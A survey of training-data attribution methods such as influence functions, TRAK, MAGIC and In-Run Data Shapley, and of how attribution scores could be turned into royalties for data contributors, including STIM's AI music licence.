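Grouping and sampling reduce the number of retraining runs, but a large language model would still need far too many. They make retraining practical for a hospital's risk score or an image classifier, and perhaps for the last stage of training a language model, which takes relatively little compute.

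### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of a training example without retraining. It starts from the model's loss, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the right answer. The gradient of the loss lists how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, give the standard formula for the influence of a training example z on the loss at a test example t:

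I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) and ∇L(t) are the gradients for the two examples. H is the Hessian, a table showing how the gradient for each weight changes when any other weight moves. The result is the rate at which the loss on t changes as z counts for more in training, so a negative number means z helps. To estimate the effect of removing z from a corpus of n examples, researchers multiply this rate by −1/n. They score an archive by adding up the scores of its documents.

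The formula compares the directions in which the two examples push the weights, and the inverse Hessian adjusts this comparison to account for the rest of the corpus. The corpus constrains some combinations of weights tightly and others loosely, so an example moves the model further when it pushes in a loosely constrained direction.

The inverse Hessian also makes the formula require far more computation. For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian has a billion billion entries, which would fill 4 million terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it would take on the order of 10²⁷ operations. Researchers therefore approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient without constructing the full Hessian. An algorithm called LiSSA does this through repeated small corrections, but it often needs thousands of them, and each takes at least as much computation as a gradient.

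EK-FAC is faster because it simplifies the Hessian itself. It ignores interactions between layers of the network and approximates each layer's part of the Hessian by combining two much smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has about 280 trillion entries. The two smaller tables have about 34 million entries in total. EK-FAC then corrects the approximation by measuring how much the gradients vary along the approximation's main directions. It takes a trained model, the training examples and the output to be explained, and produces one score per training example.

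In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) list LoGra, which compresses gradients before comparing them, among the efficient versions of influence functions. They point out that all of these methods still need at least one fully trained model.

The formula assumes that training ended at the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. A neural network's loss has many low points, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. Practical versions therefore replace the Hessian with a related matrix that always describes a bowl, and add a constant to keep the inversion stable. This makes the calculation possible, but the result may not match what retraining would show.

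Influence functions also approximate leave-one-out scores rather than Shapley values. They score a group by adding up its members' scores, which cannot account for two archives being substitutes for each other. Even perfect estimates would therefore undervalue overlapping data, such as the two medical publishers' textbooks.

### Testing the scores against retrained models

The best test of an attribution score is to retrain the model without some of the data and see whether the scores predicted the result. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned this into a standard measure, the linear datamodeling score. They drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained five models on each, 500 in all. For each half, they predicted the model's output on a test example by adding up the attribution scores of the training examples in that half. They then ranked the halves by predicted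 output and by actual output, averaged over the five models, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A score of 1 means the rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are uncorrelated.

Few people can afford to train 500 large language models, so researchers run this test on small models or on fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a finished model. The test also removes random examples, whereas a payment depends on the effect of removing one owner's archive, whose documents probably resemble each other. A method that does well on the test could therefore still estimate an archive's contribution poorly.

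One method that does very well on this measure trains models on a great many random subsets of the data and fits the scores that best predict the results. Park and colleagues treat these scores, called datamodels, as something like an ideal, but accurate ones may require training tens or even hundreds of thousands of models.

### TRAK

TRAK was designed to come close to datamodels with only a handful of trained models. It has five steps:

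1. It treats the trained network as if its output changed in a straight line when the weights move, which turns a complicated model into a simple statistical one.
2. It multiplies each example's gradient by a table of random numbers, which compresses millions of entries into a short list while roughly preserving how similar the gradients are.
3. It applies a standard formula for the effect of leaving one example out of the simple model.
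4. It repeats this for several networks, each trained on a random part of the data, and averages the results.
5. It sets small scores to zero and moves the others towards zero.

Using random subsets of the training data in the fourth step helps with duplicates. In a network trained on all the data, a duplicated example seems unimportant because its copy has the same effect. Some of the subsets contain only one of the two, which makes that example's effect easier to detect.

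On image and text classification, TRAK was about as accurate as datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation. The largest language model Park and colleagues studied had 300 million parameters (weights), which is small by current standards.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically how much error the main steps introduce. The formula in the third step adds little error. The straight-line assumption can cause an error as large as the influence itself, and so can the compression, especially when the compressed list is much shorter than the original. TRAK's ranking of the training data can therefore differ greatly from the true one. However, examples with far more influence than others still get far higher scores, so TRAK reliably finds the few most important ones.

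That is enough for debugging a model, but payment also depends on the sizes of the scores. In the theory, compression to 1% of the original length shrinks the score of a closely related example to about a hundredth, but the score of an unrelated one only to about a tenth. If a developer divided money in proportion to such scores, contributors whose data hardly mattered would get too much. The main theorems cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, so they may not apply to every large network.

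*Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) examines whether TRAK's rankings survive small changes in the training data, using an image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The ordinary way of measuring the size of a change did not guarantee the order of any pair of examples. Measuring changes relative to the natural variation in the model's own features guaranteed the order of 68.7% of pairs. A guarantee has to hold in the worst case, so a pair without one would not necessarily flip. Still, TRAK's scores alone would give little help to a contributor who disputes being ranked below a rival.

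### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) has the most accurate results so far. It calculates the influence function exactly rather than approximating it at the end of training. The algorithm works backwards from the finished model through every training step, tracking how a slight change in each example's weight would have affected the final output.

In tests that removed random 1% subsets of a CIFAR-10 classifier's training data, MAGIC's predictions had a linear datamodeling score of 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. When Gemma-2B, a Google language model with about 2 billion parameters, was fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the effects correctly, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC were wrong by orders of magnitude. MAGIC became less accurate as more data was removed, up to the tested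 maximum of 20%, because it uses a linear approximation around the full dataset and the true effect is curved.

Reaching this accuracy takes three to five times as much computation for each output as training the model. For the small image classifier, that was 15 minutes on one graphics processor. For a model that cost $10 million to train, finding out who contributed to a single answer would cost $30 million to $50 million.

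A payment scheme could avoid most of this cost, because MAGIC can estimate the influence of training data on any single number calculated from the model. If that number is the average loss over a large sample of a year's outputs, one backward pass gives every contributor's influence on the whole sample. The developer would then pay for a few training runs a year instead of a few per answer. Nobody seems to have tried this on a large commercial model. The training procedure would also have to be "smooth", meaning that small changes in the data have predictable effects, and many standard procedures aren't. Ilyas and Engstrom often avoid this problem by training normally for a few hundred steps first, but then the data used in those steps get no credit.

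### Adding up contributions during one training run

In-Run Data Shapley, the method of Wang, Mittal and colleagues, calculates contributions while the developer trains the model. Each training step uses a small batch of examples. The method asks how much each example in the batch reduced the loss on a chosen validation example, such as a passage of medical text. Because one step changes the weights only slightly, the reduction is close to

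η × ∇L(v) · ∇L(z)

where η is the size of the step, z is the training example, v is the validation example, and the dot multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. In this approximation, an example contributes the same amount whichever other examples are in the batch. Its marginal contribution is therefore the same in every joining order, so this amount is already its Shapley value for that step. By linearity, its value for the whole run is the sum over all the steps.

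Wang, Mittal and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and its estimate of the change in loss at each step was generally within 10%. A more elaborate version brought the error below 4%. Given enough memory, the fastest version runs as fast as ordinary training, because it computes the products of gradients without storing a separate gradient for each example. This made it possible to measure contributions to pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge general corpus.

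About 16% of the training text had a negative value, even though the compilers had already filtered the dataset, and removing that text made training faster and the model better. Training text also contributed substantially to the model's performance on passages that covered the same topic in completely different words. This supports paying authors for outputs that don't resemble their work, which a scheme based on copied phrases would not do.

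In-Run Data Shapley measures how much an example contributed at each training step, given weights already shaped by everyone's data. It doesn't measure how the model would have turned out without that example, which is what retraining would show. An example's value can therefore depend on when it is used. General text contributed most early in training, when the model was learning grammar and common knowledge, while text close to the test topic mattered more later. So part of a contributor's pay could depend on when the developer scheduled that contributor's data.

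*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that the developer also has to choose the validation examples before training starts. Unless the developer saved enough of the run to repeat the calculation, it cannot score an answer that a customer receives a year later. It would have to base payments on a guess about what customers will want.

Another difficulty is that the original method assumes stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training procedure, while most large models use Adam. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to rescale the adjustment of each weight. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, estimated Shapley values by retraining the same model on the same data under both procedures. The correlation between the two sets of values was only 0.06.

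Some of that disagreement may be noise, since the Shapley values of single examples can depend heavily on the random seed. But in a more direct comparison, with actual training steps, a version of the method built for Adam had a correlation above 0.99 with the true changes in utility, against about 0.74 for the original. In a separate comparison with marginal contributions under Adam, the original's correlation was about 0.11. With the new version, training runs at about 95% of normal speed, so developers have little reason to use the old one on a model trained with Adam.

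The new version was also better at tracing rewritten text. Given a lightly paraphrased passage, it ranked the original about 7th on average, while the older method ranked it about 150th. For a passage that shared only the original's topic, the ranks were about 69th and 233rd.

The four main methods that work from gradients compare as follows:

| Method | Training it needs | Cost of scoring one more output | Largest language model in these tests |
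|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | One finished model | One gradient, compared with every training example's | 7 billion parameters, fine-tuning |
| TRAK | A handful of models | One gradient per model, compared in compressed form | 300 million parameters, fine-tuning |
| MAGIC | One repeatable, smooth run | Three to five training runs | 2 billion parameters, fine-tuning |
| In-Run Data Shapley | One run, with measurements at every step | Little, if chosen before training; otherwise a repeat of the run | GPT-2, pretraining |

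### Removing influential examples and rewriting them

The 7-billion-parameter model in the table comes from an experiment by Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, which casts doubt on using EK-FAC for payments. They fine-tuned four language models and used EK-FAC to rank the training examples by their estimated influence on whether the models declined unanswerable questions, such as when AI will take over the world. They then retrained each model with the top or bottom 2.5% of examples deleted or counted twice, keeping the order of the training data fixed.

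Deleting or doubling the examples scored as most helpful had weak and inconsistent effects on how often the models declined, no more reliable than the effects of changing random examples. If the scores had been right, deleting those examples would have made the models decline less often and doubling them would have made the models decline more often, but the effects sometimes went the opposite way. Varying the strength of the change didn't help.

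Rewriting the same examples worked much better. The models refused more often when Luo and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the answers with refusals, and less often when they replaced refusals with answers. The effects were much larger than when they rewrote random examples, so EK-FAC had found examples that could strongly affect the behaviour if changed.

This is useful to a developer who wants to repair a model, but a contributor's pay is supposed to reflect what their data did as they supplied it. Deleting the data tests that, and EK-FAC failed the deletion test. The experiment mainly covered one behaviour, with a similar pattern for refusing unsafe requests, and it tested small selections of examples. EK-FAC might still estimate a large archive's effect on general ability accurately, but a developer would need to check this before basing payments on such scores.

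### Randomness and very small contributors

Training runs differ in their random starting weights and the order of the data, and no attribution method can trace the effects of these differences to a contributor. Ilyas and Engstrom separate this irreducible error from the error that a better method could remove.

Because training involves random choices, the developer can either average scores over several training runs, which measures what the data usually contribute, or fix every random choice and measure what they contributed to one particular model. The average seems fairer to a contributor who was unlucky in one run, but the customers paid for the particular model. The usual accuracy test, the linear datamodeling score, cannot evaluate attribution for a specific version of a model, as Zhang, Deng and colleagues note.

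This randomness can be much larger than the effect of a very small contributor, such as a single blog. Suppose a model's test score typically varies by 0.2 points between runs, and the blog adds 0.001 points. To reduce the noise to the size of the effect, the developer would have to train about 80,000 pairs of models, one with the blog and one without. Gradient methods avoid this problem because they don't subtract one noisy result from another, but their approximation errors can also be larger than such a small contribution. TRAK's last step would probably set the blog's score to zero.

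One option is to pay small contributors equally. Jia, Dao and colleagues prove that if no single example can change the model's predictions much, dividing the value equally is a fairly good approximation to the Shapley value. An equal split would need no computation, and a million bloggers could share one payment based on their measured combined contribution. It would reward a careful writer no more than a careless one, which defeats much of the purpose of paying by contribution, but individual scores that are mostly noise wouldn't reward the careful writer either.

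### Models built in several stages

Developers usually pretrain a chatbot, fine-tune it on example conversations, and then use reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal strengthens the model's good answers. Most of the language-model tests above cover only fine-tuning, so they produce no scores for the people who wrote the pretraining text. Zhu and Cangelosi mention one method built for training in several stages, SOURCE, which combines influence functions with tracking of the training path.

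Attribution is especially difficult in reinforcement learning because the model writes much of its own training data. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution in a case with a known cause. Nautiyal trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Ten written examples introduced the response, and a bonus reward early in reinforcement learning then strengthened it. The rewarded answers were known to matter because, in a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without them had reduced the behaviour in all three runs, while removing random answers had no effect.

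The standard gradient methods mostly found the training steps in which the model learned anything at all. They picked out the steps responsible for the behaviour being traced more than four times as often as chance, but ranking steps by gradient size alone, with no reference to that behaviour, did almost as well or better.

Within the steps, the results were unstable. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 at picking out the responsible answers in three runs with identical settings. When Nautiyal generated a new set of answers from the second run's model, the score fell from 0.62 to 0.53. A contributor paid on this basis could earn a bonus or nothing depending on which answers the developer sampled. The gradients of the trigger word were more consistent, so scoring individual words may work better than scoring whole answers. This evidence comes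 from one small model and an artificial behaviour.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model may not be trained directly on the original authors' work, so an attribution method applied to it would credit the larger model's outputs. To pay the authors, the developer would also have to trace those outputs back through the larger model's training, and errors from both steps would affect the payment. A contract could instead give the authors a fixed share of revenue from any distilled model, but that share would not be based on their measured contribution.

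### Scoring millions of outputs a day

A popular chatbot produces millions of answers a day, and computing influence scores requires comparing each answer with every document in the corpus. The first obstacle is storing the gradients. For a model with a billion weights, one document's gradient takes up 2 gigabytes at two bytes per entry, so a billion documents would need 2 billion gigabytes. If the developer compresses each gradient to 4,096 numbers, the whole corpus takes up about 8 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. But Tong and colleagues expect the largest errors when compression is this extreme.

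Sun and colleagues instead train a second model to predict the Shapley values. To train it, they draw random sets of training data, train a small model on each, and record the probability that the small model gives to an answer. The second model learns to assign values to the examples so that the values in each set add up to the recorded probability. It can then estimate the values for a new output immediately, without further retraining. The method still requires training many small models at the start, though Sun and colleagues shorten this step by training each one for only a few rounds. They tested the method only on image datasets.

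A smaller version of the chatbot could stand in for the full one. Zhang, Deng and colleagues found that a stand-in's attribution scores were close to the original's if both had the same type of architecture, even when their sizes differed. Stand-ins with a different architecture did not produce close scores, even when they were trained on the original's outputs. Even untrained models gave somewhat informative scores. Scoring with an untrained model would take very little computation, but the result suggests that these methods partly detect resemblance between examples rather than anything the model learned from them.

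A developer may save the most compute by not scoring every output. Influence scores are additive, so a developer that pays once a month can average the gradients of all the month's answers and compare the average with the corpus once. It can instead score a random sample of, for example, 10,000 answers and scale up the result. Large contributors would get nearly the same payment with either method. With sampling, a contributor whose data matters for only one answer in a million would usually get nothing and occasionally get far too much, so the developer would have to average such payments over a long period.

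Averaging works only if the payment rule lets negative scores cancel positive ones. If the developer instead sets negative scores to zero for each answer, it has to calculate every answer's scores separately before adding them up, and averaging saves much less computation.

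## Turning attribution scores into payments

An attribution score is usually a change in a model's loss or in the log-probability of an output, not an amount in dollars. It can be negative, and it contains errors. To pay contributors, a developer needs a rule that turns these scores into shares of a pool of money. The rule also determines who loses money when the scores are wrong.

### The Shapley Royalty Share

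The Shapley Royalty Share, proposed by Wang, Deng and colleagues, divides the revenue from each output separately. Suppose a customer pays for a picture, x. For every set S of copyright owners, the developer needs a model trained on the base corpus plus those owners' works. The utility of the set is

v(S) = log [ p_S(x) / p_∅(x) ]

where p_S(x) is the probability that this model gives to the picture and p_∅(x) is the probability from the base model, which has none of the owners' works. The developer calculates each owner's Shapley value φᵢ from these utilities, replaces negative values with zero, and divides by the total:

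shareᵢ = max(φᵢ, 0) / Σⱼ max(φⱼ, 0)

Taking the logarithm substantially changes the payments. Suppose painter X's works make the picture 256 times as likely, painter Y's make it 4 times as likely, and both together make it 1,024 times as likely. With logarithms to base 2, X adds 8 and Y adds 2 in either order, so X gets 80% and Y gets 20%. If the utility were the probability itself, X would get about 62% and Y about 38%, because Y's works would add far more when X's were already included.

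Wang, Deng and colleagues use log-probability as a substitute for the revenue that a model trained on each set of owners' data would have earned, which nobody knows. They concede that the efficiency axiom loses its meaning once the developer turns the values into ratios, since any set of positive numbers can be scaled to add up to 100%. A semivalue without that axiom, such as the Banzhaf value, might therefore work just as well.

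Wang, Deng and colleagues suggest multiplying each owner's average share by total revenue if the developer scores only a sample of outputs. This works only if prices and shares are unrelated. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers sell for $1 and half for $9, and a medical publisher's share is zero for the $1 answers and 20% for the $9 answers. Its average share is 10% and the average price is $5, so it would receive an average of 50 cents per answer when it should receive 90 cents. Weighting the sampled answers by price would correct this.

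### Tests on painters, logos and text

The first test used works by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. Four owners form only 16 sets, so retraining was practical, especially because each model was a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. The largest share went to the painter whose style the picture was in, whether it was an original or a generated imitation. When a prompt asked for a mixture of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso, the method credited the painters whose styles went into the result. A test with logos from Google, Sprite, Starbucks and Vodafone gave similar results.

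For text, Wang, Deng and colleagues used a language model with 410 million parameters and five domains: medical abstracts, full medical papers, Wikipedia, the code-hosting site GitHub and the proceedings of the European Parliament. GitHub had the highest value for a passage from a question-and-answer site with a lot of programming content. The parliamentary proceedings had a high value for a Swedish speech from the European Parliament, and the other four domains had values close to zero.

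The credit therefore went to the sources most people would have named. It is harder to tell whether the amounts were right, because there was no independent measure of each painter's proper share. Stable Diffusion had already learned from a huge collection of captioned web images, which almost certainly included these painters' work, so the test measured what more Van Gogh paintings added to a model that could probably imitate him already.

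Another test used requests for the logos of Coca-Cola and DHL, which none of the four paid brands had supplied. The four brands' shares were nearly equal. Wang, Deng and colleagues consider this a good result, because no owner gets a disproportionate amount. But the shares still add up to 100%, so Google, Sprite, Starbucks and Vodafone would divide the whole payment for a Coca-Cola logo. The base model had been trained on other brands' logos, and their owners would get nothing. A developer could avoid overpaying the four brands by reducing the total payment whenever their data hardly changes the probability of the output.

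An unrelated output does not always lead to an equal split either. When the text was a set of simple mathematics problems, every domain except Wikipedia had a very low or negative value. If negative values were set to zero, Wikipedia would receive nearly all the money, even if it had helped only a little.

### Paying only the most influential items

*Computational Copyright* (Deng and Ma, 2023) models its royalty on YouTube's Content ID, which recognises copyrighted music in uploaded videos and can send the revenue to the music's owners. A music generator's developer would put its subscription and advertising income into pools, divide each pool among the generated songs according to how often people played them, and then trace each song back to the training music.

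The tracing uses estimates of leave-one-out scores. In a later version of the paper, the rankings from LoGra, the compressed form of influence functions, had a correlation of 0.41 with the results of retraining on pop songs, compared with 0.01 to 0.07 for three automatic measures of musical similarity. Some training pieces sounded unlike a generated song, so a royalty based on similarity would have paid their composers nothing. Yet these pieces had high influence scores, and removing them made the model markedly less likely to produce that song.

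The later version also simulates three ways of paying only the K most influential pieces for each generated song. The developer can split the money equally among them, in proportion to their scores, or by rank, so that the first piece gets twice as much as the second and three times as much as the third. The simulation covered 500 generated songs and 28,000 training pieces. The table gives the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every piece earns the same and close to 1 when a few earn everything. The last column gives the coefficient calculated for an equal split among K pieces drawn at random.

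| Pieces paid per song (K) | Equal split | By score | By rank | Equal split, random pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 500 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.19 |

Deng and Ma say a platform can adjust K to balance rewards for the most influential contributors against broader participation. The random column suggests that K mostly controls the number of payments. With K at 1, 500 songs can lead to payments for at most 500 of the 28,000 pieces, so income is extremely unequal however good the scores are. With K at 500, income is much more equal, but choosing pieces at random would make it more equal still. The simulation also measures income per piece, not per musician, so it can't show how much a label with thousands of recordings would earn.

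This rule takes far less computation than the Shapley Royalty Share, since it doesn't require a model for every set of owners. But an owner with a thousand recordings that each rank just below the cutoff gets nothing, even if removing all thousand would make the model much worse. The Shapley Royalty Share would account for that loss because it adds and removes whole collections.

### Training data that scores highly for every output

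Some training items rank near the top for almost anything a model produces, so payments based on raw scores would go to their owners almost every time. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is in music generators. The researchers fine-tuned four models on 30,000 ten-second segments and generated 480 outputs from each. They then split each segment's score for an output into three parts: the segment's average over all the outputs, a further part shared by a cluster of similar outputs, and a remainder specific to that output.

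The size of the first part depended heavily on the attribution method. It made up between 11% and 40% of the variation in scores for a method that multiplies gradients together, as much as 65% for one that adds up such products over several points in training, and between 1% and 4% for versions of TRAK. Chance alone would give 0.2%. These are percentages of variation, not of money, but they suggest that a developer's choice of method could redirect a good deal of income to the same few owners.

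This part of the score reflects the models' real dependence on those segments. When Han and colleagues removed the tenth of the segments with the highest average scores and fine-tuned the models again, the models became less likely to produce the outputs than after the removal of a random tenth. A developer could pay for this general usefulness from one fund, perhaps as a flat annual fee, and for influence on particular outputs from another. Someone would still have to decide how big each fund should be.

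*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) proposes a faster way to compute attribution scores but advises caution about using them for pay at all. It warns that scores alone do not establish that anyone copied a work or owes compensation for it.

### Fixed fees and royalties

If scores are noisy, a contributor whose pay depends on them is partly gambling. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, ask how much of a music creator's pay should depend on the score. The creator can be a single musician or a record label, and licenses a whole catalogue for

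payment = f + ρ × â × π

Here f is a fixed fee, ρ is the royalty rate, â is the catalogue's measured contribution and π is the developer's revenue. Creators in the model dislike risk, so they value a contract at its average payment minus half their risk aversion, α, times the variance of the payment.

A developer that cares only about profit and doesn't mind risk would set the royalty to zero. Suppose a musician would accept $1,000 for certain, but the developer instead offers a royalty that will come to either nothing or $2,000, with equal chances. The musician might want another $100 on average to accept the risk, so the developer would pay an average of $1,100 for recordings it could have had for $1,000. A start-up short of cash, however, might well prefer royalties, because it would owe little if its product failed.

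A royalty therefore needs some other justification. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suppose that the developer, an auditor or a regulator wants pay to follow contribution for its own sake, and they work out a benchmark rate. It depends on the informativeness of the scores, the slope of a catalogue's true contribution, a*, on its measured contribution:

I = Cov(â, a*) / Var(â)

If informativeness is 0.2, a measured contribution 10 units higher goes with a true contribution 2 units higher on average. When the errors are random and unrelated to the true contributions, informativeness equals SNR / (1 + SNR), where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of the true contributions divided by the variance of the errors.

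The benchmark rewards a royalty for moving together with the true contribution and penalises it for risk. The reward grows in proportion to ρ and the penalty grows with its square, so there is a single best rate:

ρ = I / α, kept between 0 and 1

With risk aversion of 2 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.05, informativeness is about 0.048 and the royalty rate is about 2.4%. A ratio of 1 raises informativeness to 0.5 and the rate to 25%, and perfect scores would raise the rate to 50%. The model measures contributions relative to their average, so the fixed fee covers an average month. At the 2.4% rate, a musician whose measured contribution was worth $10,000 more than average would get about $240 on top of the fee.

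These percentages shouldn't be taken too literally, because the benchmark gives the match between pay and contribution a weight of one, which the theory doesn't require. A regulator who cared twice as much about the match would double every rate below the cap. The more solid result is that the noisier a creator's scores are, the larger the fixed share of that creator's pay should be.

### How informative the scores are for real catalogues

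Zhang, Jiang and colleagues then measured informativeness directly. They fine-tuned Stable Audio Open, a model that generates recordings, on 475 tracks by 22 artists, and trained 22 more versions that each left out one artist. They measured an artist's true contribution to a generated clip by how much the model's loss on that clip rose when the artist's catalogue was missing. On 200 clips, they compared this with scores from EK-FAC and D-TRAK, a version of TRAK for this type of model. They repeated the comparison with 100 artists and a model that generates melodies and harmonies as symbols, using scores from LoGra and TRAK.

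Only one of the 22 artists, a classical musician with 31 tracks, had scores precise enough for a royalty to beat a fixed fee under the benchmark. The musician qualified only with D-TRAK and only if risk aversion was 1 or less. EK-FAC gave the same musician scores with the opposite sign. None of the 100 artists in the second experiment qualified with either method.

The two audio methods ranked the artists for each clip about equally poorly, with correlations of about 0.05 with the true ranking. But their scores differed in scale by a factor of roughly a thousand, so a contract that paid a fixed amount per point would pay about a thousand times as much under one method as under the other. Dividing each score by the total would correct only a difference in scale that was the same for every artist, and here the scale also varied from artist to artist. To correct that variation, the developer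 would have to retrain the model without each artist in turn, which these methods are meant to avoid.

With risk aversion of 2, current attribution scores closed about 10% of the welfare gap between no attribution and perfect attribution. Closing half the gap would require a signal-to-noise ratio 25 to 40 times as high.

The correlation of 0.05 is far below the 0.41 that Deng and Ma reported for LoGra. The gap may be partly because Deng and Ma removed random sets of music, while Zhang, Jiang and colleagues removed one artist at a time. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also tested LoGra, using the same type of model as Deng and Ma and music from the same collection, and its rankings were about as weak as those for audio. Payment depends on what each artist contributed, so the artist test is more relevant. It may be too harsh, though, because the audio experiment trained only one model without each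 artist, so some of the "true" contribution was probably training noise that no method could have predicted.

Competition between developers may do little to improve attribution scores. In the model, each creator licenses to only one developer and chooses the one whose scores are more informative for their catalogue, because that developer can offer the better contract. If the leader's scores have an informativeness of 0.5 and its rival's have 0.3, the rival gains nothing by improving to 0.4, since it would still lose the creator. A rival that expects to stay behind has no reason to spend money on better attribution, even though creators would benefit from it.

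### The developer's own share

None of these rules determines how much the developer should keep for its computers, engineers and existing model. Wang, Deng and colleagues expect developers will usually choose the figure themselves, but also offer a way to calculate it. They add the developer to the game as another player and assign zero utility to any set of contributors that excludes it.

In the earlier example, A and B hold identical data worth 60, and C's different data always adds 30. The developer is equally likely to join first, second, third or last. The data already there is worth 0, 50, 80 or 90 on average, respectively, and the developer gets credit for that value because it turns the data into a model. Its Shapley value is the average of these four numbers, 55 out of 90, so the three contributors share the remaining 35.

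Overlap between contributors increases the developer's share. If k contributors hold the same data and are the only contributors, the developer gets k/(k + 1) of the total, which is half with one contributor and 90% with nine. If three contributors each hold a dataset that is useless without the other two, the developer and each contributor get a quarter. In tests with a picture in Van Gogh's style and a logo like Sprite's, the developer's share was much larger than any data owner's.

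The calculation treats the developer as irreplaceable, which is often wrong. One developer and one indispensable archive would split the money equally, but if a second developer could train an equally good model, the archive's Shapley value would rise to two-thirds of the money. The split would then depend as much on the number of rival developers as on the data.

Other proposals divide the money among more people. The *Shapley Values-Powered Framework* separates a picture's style from its content. The model's developer would get much of the reward for a space shuttle painted in Van Gogh's style, because Van Gogh never painted one, while the artist would get all of it for a near copy of an existing painting. The framework could also give shares to the person who wrote the prompt and the site that sold the picture.

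*AME* calculates Shapley values for training images, the base model, the work of fine-tuning and the prompt, using similarity to the final picture as the utility. Even unrelated pictures have some similarity, so they would earn money. To prevent this, the method divides a contributor's credit by 101 in the smallest sets if its similarity on its own is below 0.5. It also takes about 10% off contributions made one stage before the final output. The constants were chosen to match people's judgments about who deserved what. This is reasonable, but it means the split between artists and developers partly reflects opinion, and either side could argue for different numbers.

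### Why a contribution share is not a market price

A share based on contribution describes what data did for a model, but the price a buyer and a seller agree on depends on what each could do without the other. In the profit-maximising contract of Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, the fixed fee equals the creator's outside option, which is what the creator could get by not licensing. As long as the catalogue is worth more than that to the developer, its contribution doesn't affect the fee.

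Suppose a catalogue adds $100,000 to a developer's income and its owner could earn $20,000 by keeping it off the market. An unknown musician facing a take-it-or-leave-it offer would get about $20,000. A major label with equal bargaining power would get $60,000, which is the $20,000 plus half of the remaining $80,000, even though the catalogue contributes the same amount in both cases. Costs set another limit. If an archive is worth $100,000 to a developer but costs $150,000 to digitise, it won't be digitised for that developer, however the developer and the archive's owner divide the money.

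Prices also depend on what other contributors do. Take the two medical publishers whose textbooks cover nearly the same material, and suppose each extra correct answer is worth $100 to the developer. Together their books add 22 correct answers, worth $2,200. But if publisher A expects B to sell, A's books add only 2 correct answers, so A can't ask for more than $200, and B is in the same position. The developer could get both sets of books for about $400. The Shapley value would give each publisher $1,100. If the publishers bargained together, they could ask for up to $2,200.

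Complementary data create the opposite problem. If X-rays and diagnoses are worth $90,000 together and nothing apart, each owner can threaten to withhold their data and demand the whole $90,000. Their demands could add up to $180,000, and there may be no deal.

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu et al., 2022) analyses externalities in markets for personal data, where one person's decision to share data affects others who had no say in it. One person's data can reveal something about similar people, who then have less reason to protect their own data and will accept less money for it. Prices fall, and people share more than is good for them as a group. A low price in such a market is therefore poor evidence that people care little about their data.

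Something similar can happen to musicians. In the model of Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, a music generator improves as more musicians license their catalogues, and its songs take listeners away from human performers. If other musicians' licences reduce what an artist can earn independently from $20,000 to $12,000, the developer can now offer that artist $12,000 for the same catalogue, because refusing would not recover the lost $8,000.

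## Payment schemes in use and proposals in law

Most schemes that now pay contributors divide the money without estimating how much each contributor's data affected the model. They base payments on the number of works or past sales, or give everyone the same amount. The music industry has moved furthest towards paying by attribution, but attribution still determines only part of each payment.

### STIM's music licence

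STIM collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Sweden. In September 2025 it launched a licence that lets AI companies train on its members' music. The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose customers make cover versions and AI-generated songs. Euronews (2025) reported that licensees pay licence fees and a share of revenue, and that artists are also paid upfront when a company trains on their works. Any AI company that meets STIM's criteria can apply, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sweden's STIM has launched the world's first AI license*.

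STIM divides payments for training equally among all the works in the licence, but uses attribution to divide payments for generated songs. It requires the AI company to have its output analysed by a provider such as Sureel. Sureel's software calculates how much a given training example influenced an output, according to *Sweden's STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music*. Where attribution doesn't give a reliable basis for payment, STIM bases it on how the AI company used the works in training.

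Suppose the licence covers 1,000 works, and a company pays 100,000 kronor for training and another 100,000 for its generated songs. Every work earns 100 kronor from the first payment. The second is divided by measured influence, so a work with 2% of the influence earns another 2,000 kronor and a work with none earns nothing more. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues analysed a similar contract, with a fixed fee and a royalty. Because the first payment is shared equally, a composer whose score is wrongly low still gets something.

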